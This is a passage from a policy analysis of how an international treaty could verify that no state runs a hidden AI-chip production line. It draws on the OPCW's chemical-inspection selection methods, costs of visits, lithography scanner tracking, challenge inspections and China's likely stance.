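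Using the square root of the number of sites is a compromise. If a country's odds of a visit were proportional to its number of sites, a few large countries would receive nearly all the visits. Inspectors would keep returning to the same few plants in small countries if every country had equal odds, as in the early years.

The OPCW still calls the method interim, 14 years after introducing it. Under the Convention, proposals from member states should also influence the choice of sites, but members have never agreed how.

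### What the score achieved

The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023), which seems to be its latest published review, covers the visits planned for 2022. Sites with a score of 100 or more made up 22% of all inspectable OCPFs and accounted for 40% of the planned visits. A high-scoring site was therefore about 2.4 times as likely to be chosen as a lower-scoring one. That difference is modest, given that the scores of individual sites can differ several hundredfold. In 2011 the OPCW had expected high-scoring sites to get 54% of the visits.

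Nearly all of the targeting came from the pools. Within a pool, the OPCW found that the score had "little to no impact" on which sites it picked. Low scorers even did better than their numbers would suggest:

| Score | Share of sites in pool A, 2022 | Share of planned visits to pool A, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 14% | 25% |
| 10 to 99 | 49% | 33% |
| 100 or more | 37% | 42% |

The country points probably explain this result, although the review doesn't say so. Suppose one country has a single site in pool A, with a score of 10, and another has 350 sites with an average score of 100. If the points are based on the number of sites, the lone site gets 1.5 points and each of the 350 gets 0.03. If they are based on scores, the lone site gets about 2.6 points and an average site in the other country gets 0.27. Either way, the lone site is at least nine times as likely to receive a visit,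 although its score is a tenth as high.

Dividing the sites into thirds within each country adds to the problem. Every country with more than a couple of unvisited sites has a top third, even if none of its sites would interest a weapons-maker. The sites in that third then compete in pool A with pesticide plants in other countries.

The OPCW accepts some of this loss for diplomatic reasons. Under its guidelines, at least half of the countries with inspectable industrial sites, and preferably 60%, should receive a visit each year. The 2022 plan covered 42 of the 79 countries, or 53%. Chance also has a large effect on how many visits a country gets. Countries with 105 to 160 sites were due to receive anywhere from two to nine visits.

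The pools are becoming less useful as inspectors work through them. By 2022, three-quarters of the countries had almost no unvisited sites left, and the OPCW expected that within a few years only four or five would still have many. In 2024, according to the OPCW, members were still discussing how well the selection worked.

The published results describe planned visits rather than actual ones. The 2022 budget covered only 110 OCPF visits, but the review analysed a list of 162 to allow comparison with earlier years.

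### A score for display and MEMS plants

A chip inspectorate could calculate a similar score from the one-page declaration form proposed earlier. It might multiply five factors:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Tools for round silicon wafers | 1 if none; 2 if some of the five main kinds; 7 if all five |
| Total cleanroom area | 1 under 2,000 m²; 2 up to 10,000; 4 up to 50,000; 6 above that |
| Unused cleanroom area | 3 if 2,000 m² or more; otherwise 1 |
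| Reportable change in the past year | 2 if yes; 1 if no |
| Time since the last visit | ½ in the first year after a visit that raised no questions; otherwise 1 |

Of the five invented plants used to test the triggers, four would have to be declared. Assuming that none has had a visit, they would score as follows:

| Plant | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Emptied display plant | 1 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 | 24 |
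| Small MEMS plant with a circuit line and a newly bought scanner | 7 × 1 × 1 × 2 × 1 | 14 |
| Working display plant | 1 × 6 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 6 |
| LED maker | 1 × 2 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 2 |

The order seems right. In a year without changes, the MEMS plant would score 7, just above the working display plant. But the gaps between the scores mean very little. There is no evidence that an emptied plant is four times as useful to a violator as a working one, so the inspectorate should use the scores only to sort plants into groups.

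A plant that declares an immersion or extreme ultraviolet scanner shouldn't need a score at all. Inspectors should simply go there.

A visit should lower a plant's chip score less, and for less time, than it lowers a chemical site's score under the OPCW's formula. Under that formula, a site visited last year has a tenth of its normal score and takes ten years to recover, so its owner knows another visit soon is unlikely. A search that finds no chip line is reassuring for a year at most. Halving a plant's score for one year after a visit would spread the visits around without making a return visit unlikely for a decade.

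The inspectorate should also sort plants from all countries into one set of groups. With a cut-off at 6, the high-relevance group would contain display plants, MEMS plants with circuit lines, and large empty cleanrooms. Inspectors would seldom visit a country with none of these. Some diplomats would dislike that, but a visit to an LED maker just to include its country would be largely wasted.

Ordinary fabs that make older kinds of chip would need a separate draw with its own budget. They own all five kinds of tool, and the large ones would score 28 or 42 in a year without changes, so they would take most of the visits in a shared draw.

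All of these values are guesses, as were the OPCW's first ones. The OPCW created the first version of its score in 2000 and changed the product values in 2011 to match what inspectors had found at the plants. A chip inspectorate would start with no such experience. For the first few years, it might choose a third of its visits without regard to the score, then compare the plants' scores with what inspectors found.

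### The limit on visits to one country

The Chemical Weapons Convention limits how many visits a country has to accept each year at OCPFs and at plants that make Schedule 3 chemicals, the listed chemicals that industry makes in bulk. The combined limit is 20, or three plus 5% of the declared sites, whichever is lower. No single site has to accept more than two visits a year.

| Declared sites | Most visits in a year | Average chance of a visit at that limit |
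|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 100 | 8 | 8% |
| 340 | 20 | 5.9% |
| 600 | 20 | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

The maximum stops rising at 340 sites. China reached it exactly in 2016, with seven visits to Schedule 3 plants and 13 to OCPFs. (Eight visits to Schedule 2 plants and 11 connected with chemical weapons that Japan abandoned in China don't count towards it.)

When the draw picks more sites in a country than the limit allows, the OPCW gives the extra visits to other countries. The OPCW found that, for 2022, this lowered the correlation between a country's number of sites and its number of visits from 0.98 to 0.89. Asian countries had 59% of the inspectable sites and were due to receive 51% of the visits.

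Large countries also gain from the limit on visits. Above 340 sites, the number of visits stays the same, so each additional harmless plant a government declares lowers the odds of a visit to all the others. A government with something to hide would have a reason to declare many harmless plants. A strong relevance score removes most of this advantage, since a few hundred extra LED makers would not affect the odds at a display plant.

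Copying the chemical formula into a chip treaty would cause the opposite problem if the list were short. A country with 120 declared plants would have to accept only nine visits a year. By the estimates above, China might have 140 to 340 plants that file the full form, including older fabs, so it would get 10 to 20 visits. A better rule would be three visits plus 15% of declared plants, still with a maximum of 20, which a country would reach at 114 plants.

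Drafters should not count follow-up visits toward the limit. If inspections raised serious questions at 2% of innocent plants, 20 visits a year would lead to about one follow-up every two and a half years, which would add very little burden. If follow-ups did count, inspectors would have to choose between resolving those questions and visiting another plant.

### The odds of finding a hidden line

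Suppose a country has 600 declared plants and receives 20 visits a year. If inspectors choose plants entirely at random, each plant has a 3.3% chance of a visit in any given year and about a 10% chance over three years, and would be visited once every 30 years on average.

Now suppose 50 plants score as highly relevant and inspectors make 17 of the 20 visits to them. Each of the 50 has a 34% chance of a visit in a year and a 71% chance over three years. The other 550 plants share the remaining three visits, so each plant's chance falls to about 0.5% a year.

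A visit is useful only if inspectors find the line. The last two columns of the table use the previous section's guesses that they would find it about nine times in ten at a small MEMS plant and half the time at a very large display plant.

| Selection | Plant with the hidden line | Visited within 3 years | Found within 3 years, if visits succeed 90% of the time | Found within 3 years, if visits succeed 50% of the time |
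|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely random | Any of the 600 | 10% | 9% | 5% |
| Weighted | One of the 50 | 71% | 67% | 43% |
| Weighted | One of the other 550 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

The 43% is probably too high, because it assumes that visits are independent, and a false wall that fools one team may well fool the next. If the same trick worked every time, the figure would be 36%.

Three years may also be too generous. If installing and adjusting the tools takes most of a year, and the line can then make the dies for 100,000 chips in only two months, inspectors have roughly one year to find the line before it has done serious damage. For one of the 50 high-relevance plants, the chance of discovery within a year is about 31% if visits succeed 90% of the time and 17% if they succeed half the time.

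Inspectors' odds improve if the violator needs more than one plant. If a logic line were in one of the 50 plants and a packaging line in another, inspectors would have a 57% chance of visiting at least one of the two within a year.

To have an even chance of finding a line within three years, inspectors would need to make about 12 visits a year to the 50 high-relevance plants if visits succeed 90% of the time, or 21 if they succeed half the time. If they had to cover all 600 plants, they would need about 138 or 248 visits a year, respectively. Twenty visits a year are therefore roughly enough for the short list but far too few for the full one. Even 40 visits a year, assigned at random across all 600 plants, would give inspectors less than a one-in-five chance over three years.

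Whether an even chance of detection is enough to deter cheating depends on the government. One that expected sanctions or a renewed chip race with a rival might give up its plan if the chance of being caught were 20%, while one that thought its survival was at stake might go ahead even at 80%.

### A violator who knows the formula

One partly valid objection to weighting is that a government that knows the formula can put its production line in one of the 550 plants that inspectors rarely visit.

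The loss depends on how much worse those plants are for hiding a chip line. Suppose that, without inspections, a project always succeeds in a high-relevance plant but only 70% of the time in an ordinary one, where orders for chip tools look odd and someone may notice. Suppose also that inspectors find the line whenever they visit the plant that houses it. The table shows the violator's chance of going undetected for three years.

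| Visits to the 50 | Visits to the other 550 | Success in one of the 50 | Success in one of the 550 | Violator's best chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 (purely random) | 18.3 | 90% | 63% | 90% |
| 7 | 13 | 64% | 65% | 65% |
| 12 | 8 | 44% | 67% | 67% |
| 17 | 3 | 29% | 69% | 69% |

Weighting the visits helps even though the violator knows how they are weighted. It makes the best plants too risky for the violator to use and leaves only worse ones, which reduces its chance of success from 90% to between 65% and 69%. The exact split of visits matters little.

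Seven visits would be too few if inspectors often miss violations. If inspectors detect a violation in only half of their visits to a violating plant, a violator at one of the 50 plants would escape detection 80% of the time with seven visits, 68% with twelve and 57% with seventeen. Twelve to seventeen visits would therefore be a sensible range.

The 70% is an invented figure, and the result depends on it. If ordinary plants were just as useful to a violator as the 50, a random draw would be best, but that would also mean the score does not measure usefulness. If ordinary plants were only 30% as useful, 17 visits to the 50 would be almost exactly right.

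Twenty visits can't cover 550 plants, so no way of dividing the visits among them brings the violator's chance of success much below 65%. Visits would mostly push a hidden line to places where it is harder to build, and catching it there would also require some other method.

Based on these numbers, it also seems safe for the inspectorate to publish its formula. Secret weights would make a violator's choice harder, but governments would suspect bias whenever inspectors came back to the same company. The OPCW publishes its formula and keeps the draw unpredictable. Its staff run simulations, correct and freeze the data, and then the Director-General runs the program that selects the sites. A chip inspectorate could do the same and vary the number of high-relevance visits from year to year within the published range.

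### What the visits would cost

In 2024 the OPCW spent 1,141 inspector-days on 137 OCPF visits, or 8.3 inspector-days per visit. Two to four inspectors usually go and the inspection lasts a day, so the figure must also include travel, preparation or report-writing. Visits to Schedule 2 plants took 18 inspector-days each.

Two rough methods give very different costs for a visit. The first divides the verification budget by the number of days inspectors worked. The OPCW (2025) budgeted €33.2 million for verification in 2026, out of €82.9 million in total. Inspectors worked 3,530 days on all inspections in 2024, including the special missions in Syria and elsewhere. That gives about €9,400 per inspector-day and nearly €80,000 per OCPF visit. Both averages include the offices, training and software that support inspectors.

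An extra visit costs much less. The same budget raises industry inspections from 210 in 2026 to 241 in 2027 and verification funding by €960,000. That is about €31,000 per additional inspection, or €2,800 per inspector-day if each visit takes the 2024 average number of inspector-days for industry visits. Other verification costs may have changed between the two years, so the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

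Suppose a chip inspectorate made 100 visits a year to adjacent plants around the world. If 75 visits took eight inspector-days each, and the other 25, to very large display plants, each took ten inspectors three days including travel, the total would be 1,350 inspector-days. At the OPCW's prices this would cost between €4 million and €13 million a year, which even at the high end is less than the price of a typical immersion scanner. The lower figure is more relevant because the inspectorate would already exist to monitor the declared AI chip fabs, but chip engineers might expect higher pay than chemists.

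The inspectorate could save some money by combining trips. In 2024, OPCW teams made 54 "sequential" missions, going straight from one site to another, usually in the same country. A team already in the country might give a violator at a nearby chemical plant a useful warning, but this matters less for a chip line, which can't be moved in a week.

### 210 visits or 241

For several years the OPCW's members have been discussing whether to return to 241 industry inspections a year, the number before the pandemic. The current budget delays the return until 2027. India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027*, a statement to the conference that approved the budget, argues that going back to 241 would restore the old number, not increase it. India suggested paying for the extra visits with money left over from 2024 if funds ran short, and wanted savings in administration.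 It praised the OPCW for not asking members for a larger budget overall.

Britain agrees with India about the number. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties* welcomed the return to 241, and the government repeated its support in March 2026. But the higher number isn't certain, because members set the 2027 budget provisionally and planned to reassess the finances during 2026.

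For an average plant, the 31 disputed visits make little difference. If all of them went to OCPFs, the yearly chance of a visit would rise by 0.7 percentage points from about 3%. Sending all 31 to sites with scores of 100 or more would raise the chance there by about three points. The OPCW could probably gain more by repairing its formula than by winning the argument over the number of visits, though it could do both.

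Lack of money could reduce the visits by far more than 31. The OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, announced in November 2026 that the organisation would freeze part of its work from 1 December because of unpaid contributions (RIA Novosti, *ОЗХО заморозит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов по взносам*, 2026). The OPCW has a reserve for late payments, but its members want to keep only €8 million to €9 million in it. Deutsch reported that a quarter of the annual budget was missing, which is more than twice that amount. When members approved the budget, 32 countries were in arrears.

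A chip inspectorate would be more exposed to late payment, because the United States and China would probably be both its largest contributors and the main countries it was meant to check. Either could reduce the number of visits by paying late. Members could guard against this by depositing several years of funding for visits before inspections begin. At the prices above, three years of visits to adjacent plants would cost between €12 million and €39 million.

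## Could tool tracking and challenge inspections do the job instead?

The best argument against covering adjacent plants is that a state needs a lithography scanner to run a hidden chip line, but doesn't need a display plant to hide it in. If inspectors could account for every advanced scanner, they would notice one missing whether its owner had moved it to a MEMS plant, a warehouse or a tunnel. Tracking high-bandwidth memory and packaging would give them two more chances to detect a hidden line.

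Scher and Thiergart use similar reasoning to recommend following chips through their narrow supply chain. Tool tracking could replace visits to adjacent plants only if four conditions held: few companies make the essential machines and inputs, China cannot make its own, older machines are too weak to matter, and inspectors can find the ones already sold. Only the first condition is mostly true today.

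### Who makes the scarce inputs

Lithography has the fewest suppliers. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* gives ASML 98.7% of the market for immersion scanners in 2024, with Nikon supplying the rest. ASML still has no commercial rival in EUV scanners, each of which has more than 100,000 components. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron lead in high-bandwidth memory, according to DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*.

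Packaging machines are much easier to get than the scanners used to make chips. SMEE, a Shanghai lithography company, has struggled to sell those scanners, but its packaging machines sold well enough that the business became a separate company in 2025. Inspectors would therefore learn more by tracking the dies and memory stacks that go into packages than by tracking the packaging machines.

Chinese companies also make many of the other tools that a logic line needs. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) reports that domestic suppliers had more than 40% of the Chinese market for etching and deposition tools in 2025, but only 18% for lithography. Since the end of that year, companies adding fab capacity in China have had to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers. Foreign toolmakers' sales records would omit a growing share of these tools, so tool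 tracking would mostly mean tracking lithography scanners.

### China's own scanners and memory

In July 2026, news outlets reported that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had begun producing immersion scanners. The company planned to make five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML shipped 131 in 2025 (Sterling, in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*). The machine reportedly prints 28-nanometre-class features in one exposure and can reach 7 nanometres with several. Nobody has published its speed or accuracy. Many of its critical parts come from Japan.

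Forecasters disagree about how soon such machines will be good enough for large-scale production. Before the July news, AI Futures Project used ASML's history to estimate that Chinese scanners would support commercial 7-nanometre production in the mid-2030s. Analysts at the bank UBS expect China to be mass-producing immersion machines in two to five years, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*.

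A hidden line could work with machines that a commercial fab would reject. Suppose a 7-nanometre-class wafer needs 100 exposures because the fab exposes many layers more than once. At about 100,000 exposures a month, the scanner assumed earlier could process 1,000 wafers. A violator making a chip like Huawei's Ascend 910C at a 40% yield would need about 660 wafers a month to produce 100,000 H100-equivalents a year. One good immersion scanner would be enough, or two if the yield were only 20%. If a Chinese machine ran at a third of that speed, the violator would need two to four of the 20 planned for 2027.

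China is much further from building its own EUV scanners. The startup Langdao Silex recently showed a 15-watt light source (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*), while ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts. Experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years. A separate prototype in Shenzhen produces EUV light but had not exposed a wafer by August 2026. For now, inspectors could treat any EUV scanner found in China as a serious anomaly.

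Memory is a less secure bottleneck. In August 2026 the Chinese company CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, a recent type of high-bandwidth memory (Reuters, *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*). Its yield had reached only 20% to 30% by October (Hess 2026, *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*). At that rate, CXMT would have to make about 1.7 to 2.5 million stacks to get the 500,000 good ones needed for 100,000 H100s. A government might pay for this even though it would make very little commercial sense.

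Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume. Yet Huawei was shipping its own version without naming the manufacturer. Treaty inspectors would need access to Huawei's purchasing records just to identify the manufacturer, even though Huawei openly sells products containing the memory.

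### Scanners sold before the treaty

China already has far more scanners than a hidden line would need. Shilov (2026), in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, reports an estimate of 343 immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, including 270 from ASML that can make 7-nanometre chips. According to Fudzilla, they include newer models that ASML shipped before the Dutch government revoked their export licences in September 2024. ASML's installed machines produce every advanced chip that China makes, so older scanners matter.

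One scanner is less than 0.4% of the 270, so inspectors would need almost perfect accounts to notice if one were missing. Few arms-control agreements have achieved that for anything made in bulk. But scanners have serial numbers, so owners could declare every machine, ASML and Nikon could hand over their sales records, and inspectors could then look at each one.

Uninstalled machines would be the hardest to account for. CXMT and another memory company, YMTC, have bought ASML scanners about three years before they need them (Dexter 2026, *Китайские производители памяти CXMT и YMTC закупили у ASML литографы*). A company could move a crated scanner to another building without interrupting production. It could also falsely claim to have dismantled one for spare parts, so the treaty should require owners to keep the frame and main components of a scrapped scanner until inspectors have seen them.

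Public estimates wouldn't be a good enough starting point. AI Futures Project estimates that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, or 45 a year. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína több száz ASML-rendszert vásárolt az elmúlt években* (2026) cites an analysis by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft that puts imports at up to 90 a year. The two estimates may cover different machines or years, but a discrepancy of even two scanners would matter to inspectors.

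Tracking a scanner's location doesn't show what it is making. Memory companies also use immersion scanners, and a company could switch some of them to logic chips without moving them. A tracking system would therefore need audits at memory fabs as well as a list of serial numbers.

Maintenance could help inspectors keep the list accurate. Takshashila Institution's *ASML's Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026) points out that chip tools wear out quickly without regular servicing. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* reports that ASML may still provide basic maintenance in China. The treaty could require ASML's engineers to report the serial number and location of every machine they service.

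American policy could make tool tracking harder. The MATCH Act, which was still a bill in August 2026, would ban servicing immersion scanners at five leading Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese fabs have been preparing for such a ban by using independent engineers and grey-market parts. A ban would probably reduce Chinese chip production, but it would also stop ASML from seeing where its machines are. Governments that want a treaty should weigh that loss before they cut off servicing.

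For Chinese-made scanners, inspectors could watch the factory gate, as they did under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah (Andersson Sundén and colleagues). Aishengna's planned output is so small that half a dozen inspectors would probably be enough. But they would have to know about every factory that assembles scanners. That would be easier than knowing about every chip plant, because Aishengna still depends on foreign parts whose sales other governments could report.

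### Inspections on suspicion

If a scanner went missing, inspectors would know that something was wrong, but not where to look. They would then need the right to visit an undeclared site at short notice.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, whether or not the site is on a list. The requesting state must name the place and explain its concern, and the other state has no right to refuse. The inspectors give at least 12 hours' notice before they arrive in the country. The inspected state must let them inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival, and they can monitor vehicles leaving the site while they wait. Once inside, they can stay for up to 84 hours.

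These delays would matter less for chips than for chemicals, because a scanner is hard to remove and a truck carrying one would be easy to spot at the gate.

The OPCW's executive council has 12 hours to stop a challenge inspection, and can do so only if three-quarters of its 41 members, or 31, agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. If the council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the opposite default, since its council must approve each inspection by consensus. Drafters of a chip-monitoring treaty should adopt the Convention's rule instead.

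No member of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has ever requested a challenge inspection, though the OPCW still trains inspectors for one, including in negotiation and handling evidence. Governments have preferred less confrontational methods. After the nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury in 2018, Britain publicly blamed Russia but asked the OPCW only for technical help in Britain. In 2024 the OPCW's special missions, mostly concerned with Syria, took 820 inspector-days.

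Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the lack of challenge inspections to politics, arguing that states don't request them when a great power backs the suspect. That fits Syria, which Russia protected, but it can't explain every case. An accuser may also have to reveal how it knows about a site. If inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim innocence and the accuser looks foolish. The accused state can also retaliate, perhaps by requesting an inspection of one of the accuser's military sites.

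Most of these difficulties would be worse under a chip treaty. China and the United States would be the main suspects as well as the main accusers, so neither would need a patron. Retaliation would be easy, and an accusation might endanger the whole agreement. The right to demand an inspection may still deter cheating even though nobody has used it, because a government planning a hidden line can't be sure that its rival never will.

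A treaty could make inspection requests less hostile by giving each side a fixed number of visits a year, perhaps five, to sites of its choice, with no reason required. A state could then inspect a site it suspected without saying so, or visit random sites to hide which ones it suspected. But each side would also have to open a few sensitive sites every year, which could be harder to accept than visits to display plants.

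### Inspections triggered by data

Unusual data could trigger an inspection without one state having to accuse another. In June 2026 Andersson Sundén and colleagues, writing for Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, proposed this for a future AI treaty. A global network would collect data on power grids, semiconductor exports and cloud computing use, along with information that companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit when the data showed anomalies, and some anomalies in computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection.

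The proposal draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. International inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other directly, which suggests that a new inspectorate could run such a network. But the database contains no close precedent for automatic challenges, and the proposal leaves calibrating the triggers to later work.

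Its triggers concern computing, but the idea would also suit chip tools. A treaty might require an inspection if any of these happened:

- a scanner was not at its declared location, and the owner hadn't explained why within two weeks
- a toolmaker's sales records listed a machine that no state had declared
- a company bought light-source parts for more scanners than it owned
- a packaging plant received more memory stacks than its declared chips needed.

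False alarms could quickly discredit the system. If owners reported on 343 scanners every three months, that would be 1,372 reports a year. An error rate of 1% would produce about 14 false alarms a year, and a rate of 0.1% would produce one or two. The treaty should therefore require inspectors to ask for an explanation first, as nuclear inspectors do, and to inspect only if the answer is late or doesn't fit the records.

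Triggers based on materials would be much less reliable. A hidden line processing 660 wafers a month would use about 1.5% as much resist and gas as SMIC's advanced lines, assuming similar use per wafer. Ordinary waste and stockpiling could easily account for a difference that small.

Automatic triggers also wouldn't determine where inspectors should go, since a missing scanner might be in any of thousands of buildings. Declarations of adjacent plants would be most useful here, because they would give inspectors the addresses of large cleanrooms with suitable power and gas. Inspectors could start with plants near the scanner's last known location, or with those owned by the same group. An automatic inspection would still fail if the government refused entry, although the refusal would be a breach that other members could see.

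### Satellites, intelligence and informants

Governments can watch each other without a treaty. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that satellite imagery and intelligence can reveal the broad outline of another state's activities, such as its investment in power supplies. But satellite images would rarely reveal a chip line inside an existing display plant.

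This kind of doubt helped keep underground tests out of the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but more inspections would have meant more chances to spy (Daley 2026, in *Proving the Negative*). Daley argues that AI verification has the same difficulty, since better assurance usually exposes more secrets. Tool tracking would limit that exposure at adjacent plants but would reveal more about fabs, because a list of scanners gives a fair idea of a chipmaker's capacity.

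Intelligence would be more useful if the treaty protected the means of gathering it. Several Cold War agreements banned interference with the other side's satellites, and some banned concealment. In the Alva Myrdal Centre's database, all ten non-interference clauses and all seven bans on concealment come from bilateral treaties, but a chip treaty with many members could include both. It could also let governments give the inspectorate information confidentially, although other members would reasonably worry that intelligence agencies were steering the inspections.

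People who work on a hidden line might be the best source of information about it. Even a small line would need a few hundred engineers and technicians, and many would recognise what they were making. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective and have strong precedents. But informants in a country with tight political control would take enormous risks, so the treaty would have to offer them and their families safety abroad.

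### Five packages compared

The table compares five ways of looking for a hidden line, with rough worldwide cost estimates. Six analysts at €200,000 each could process the declarations for about €1 million a year, or somewhat more with software. The spot checks are the 100 visits priced earlier. The tool-tracking estimate is based on yearly visits to 100 to 150 fabs with advanced scanners, at eight inspector-days each, plus six inspectors at each of four toolmakers. The combination includes tool tracking, all the declarations and 30 spot checks.

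| Package | Hidden line in an adjacent plant | Hidden line elsewhere | Yearly cost | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | Only intelligence or an informant would find it | The same | Nothing extra | Nothing |
| Declarations only | Inspectors might notice a missing plant or an inconsistent form | No help | €1–2 million | Locations, and equipment in broad ranges |
| Declarations with spot checks | A 17–31% chance of discovery within a year at the most suitable plants in a large country, much less at others | No help | €5–15 million | Also the layout and tools of visited plants |
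| Tool tracking with challenge inspections | Good chance of noticing a missing foreign scanner, less for a domestic one; hard to locate the line | The same | €7–16 million | Scanner numbers at chipmakers, sales by toolmakers, and whatever a challenge exposes |
| Combination | Best chance of noticing the line and then finding it | As for tool tracking | €9–22 million | All of the above, but from fewer visits |

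Many of the fabs in the tool-tracking estimate would have inspectors anyway because they make AI chips or high-bandwidth memory, so the extra cost of tracking their scanners could be much lower. Challenge inspections would add little to the average budget if they stayed rare.

If a treaty could include only one of these packages, tool tracking would be the best choice, because it applies to every building and concentrates on the machines that a violator would find hardest to replace. Declarations alone cost little but would do little to deter violations. They become more useful alongside tool tracking, when inspectors have a missing scanner to look for.

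Inspections add more when tool tracking works poorly. Suppose inspections have a 25% chance of finding a line in one of the most suitable adjacent plants within a year, and the two methods work independently. If tracking has an 80% chance of exposing the line, adding inspections raises the combined chance to 85%. If tracking has only a 30% chance, perhaps because the scanners are Chinese-made and nobody outside China has counted them, inspections raise it to about 48%. With only 30 inspections worldwide, the gain would be smaller in both cases.

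Spot checks are therefore least useful now, while one Dutch company makes almost all advanced scanners, and would become more useful if China began making them in quantity. A treaty could start with declarations and tool tracking, then add regular visits to adjacent plants once domestic scanner production passed an agreed level, such as 20 machines a year. Under Aishengna's plans, production would reach that level in 2027. If inspectors were permanently stationed at the company's gate by then and no scanners were missing, members could reasonably postpone the visits.

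## Would China and other industrial states accept such duties?

China would probably accept a short list of plants and a fixed number of visits, but it would have good reason to refuse a list that covered its whole display and solar industries. The evidence is mostly indirect. It comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which China has opened ordinary civilian chemical plants to foreign inspectors for more than two decades, but governments don't compete over pesticides as they do over chips.

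### China's record on chemicals

China had received 710 OPCW inspections by March 2025, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). Perhaps 200 of them were not industry inspections, and many of those were visits to chemical weapons that Japan abandoned in China. In its 2023 position paper, China said it had more declared and inspected industrial facilities than any other member. It counted 75 industry inspections, or 15 a year, from 2018 to 2022, a period that included the pandemic. To help the OPCW catch up, China opened five temporary points of entry, let teams travel between provinces to visit several plants in one trip, and admitted inspectors during public holidays.

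China already has the offices it would need for a chip treaty. An office in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles the daily work on declarations and inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and provinces have their own agencies, as do some cities and counties with a large chemical industry. The same ministry regulates solar manufacturers. A limit of 20 chip visits a year would be lower than the 28 industry inspections China received under the Convention in 2016.

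### What China wants changed

In its position paper, China asks that any reform of chemical inspections place no additional burden on industry. It also wants inspectors to have less discretion in judging results, and disputes to disrupt production as little as possible. A new list of display and solar plants would be an additional burden. But China was writing about changes to a treaty it had already joined, and it accepted the original burdens when it ratified that treaty.

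China also argues that geographical balance should be the primary factor in choosing which OCPFs, the Convention's broadest class of plant, to visit. The Convention lists it as one of three factors but doesn't rank them. Part of China's concern is that first visits would be concentrated in the countries that still had many unvisited OCPFs, since the OPCW expected the number of countries with any to fall from 50 to 30 within five to eight years. China therefore suggested treating a site as unvisited if its first inspection was long ago, which would put plants in smaller countries back into the main draw.

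Balancing inspections geographically would work badly for adjacent plants. China has about half the world's display plants, so an inspectorate that put this balance first would make many of its visits to LED makers in countries with little else to inspect.

Another Chinese request would suit a chip treaty better. Companies increasingly use certain phosphorus chemicals as flame retardants, and sites that handle these chemicals now make up 60–70% of all declared Schedule 2 facilities. China wants the OPCW to review the risk at these sites and inspect them less often. It could make the same argument about solar plants, which are numerous and nearly useless to a violator. Leaving them out would barely weaken inspections and would cut the number of Chinese plants under an industry-wide trigger from 450–1,090 to 165–385.

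### India, Britain and the number of inspections

India and the UK both want the OPCW to return to 241 industry inspections a year, so the dispute isn't simply between rich and developing countries. In *Administrative and Financial Matters*, a statement to the OPCW's executive council, India regretted the lower number for 2026 and said the budget could cover 241 without growing in cash terms.

China told the same council in October 2025 that it still had concerns about the number of industry inspections but would join the consensus on the budget (*中国代表团在禁化武组织第110届执理会议题10(e)“2026-2027双年度项目和预算”下所作的发言*). It didn't say whether the number was too high, but that seems likely, since it praised the freeze on members' contributions and described itself as the second-largest contributor. A month later, the foreign ministry's *China's Position Paper on Upholding Multilateralism, Solidarity and Cooperation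 at the OPCW* (2025) called for reform of industry inspections and more money for developing countries' priorities.

India's support for chemical inspections is weak evidence about chip inspections, because India has few display or MEMS plants. China's conduct is more informative. It complained about the chemical inspections but didn't block them. It also wants the OPCW to keep deciding by consensus. The same rule in a chip treaty would let China veto any decision the members had postponed, so drafters who want visits to begin after a few years should put the start date in the original text.

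### Why chips are harder

China's cooperation on chemicals shows that it can host inspectors and tolerate random visits to plants that nobody suspects. But chemical weapons have little commercial value and nearly every government has renounced them, while AI chips are valuable, legal and central to the rivalry between China and the United States. China's record on chemicals therefore can't be used to predict how it would act if information from inspections helped a competitor.

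A Chinese official might worry more about the declaration form than about the visit. The form would show how many silicon-wafer tools each plant has, and visiting inspectors would see who made them. American officials could then identify the foreign machines that Chinese companies still depend on and restrict them.

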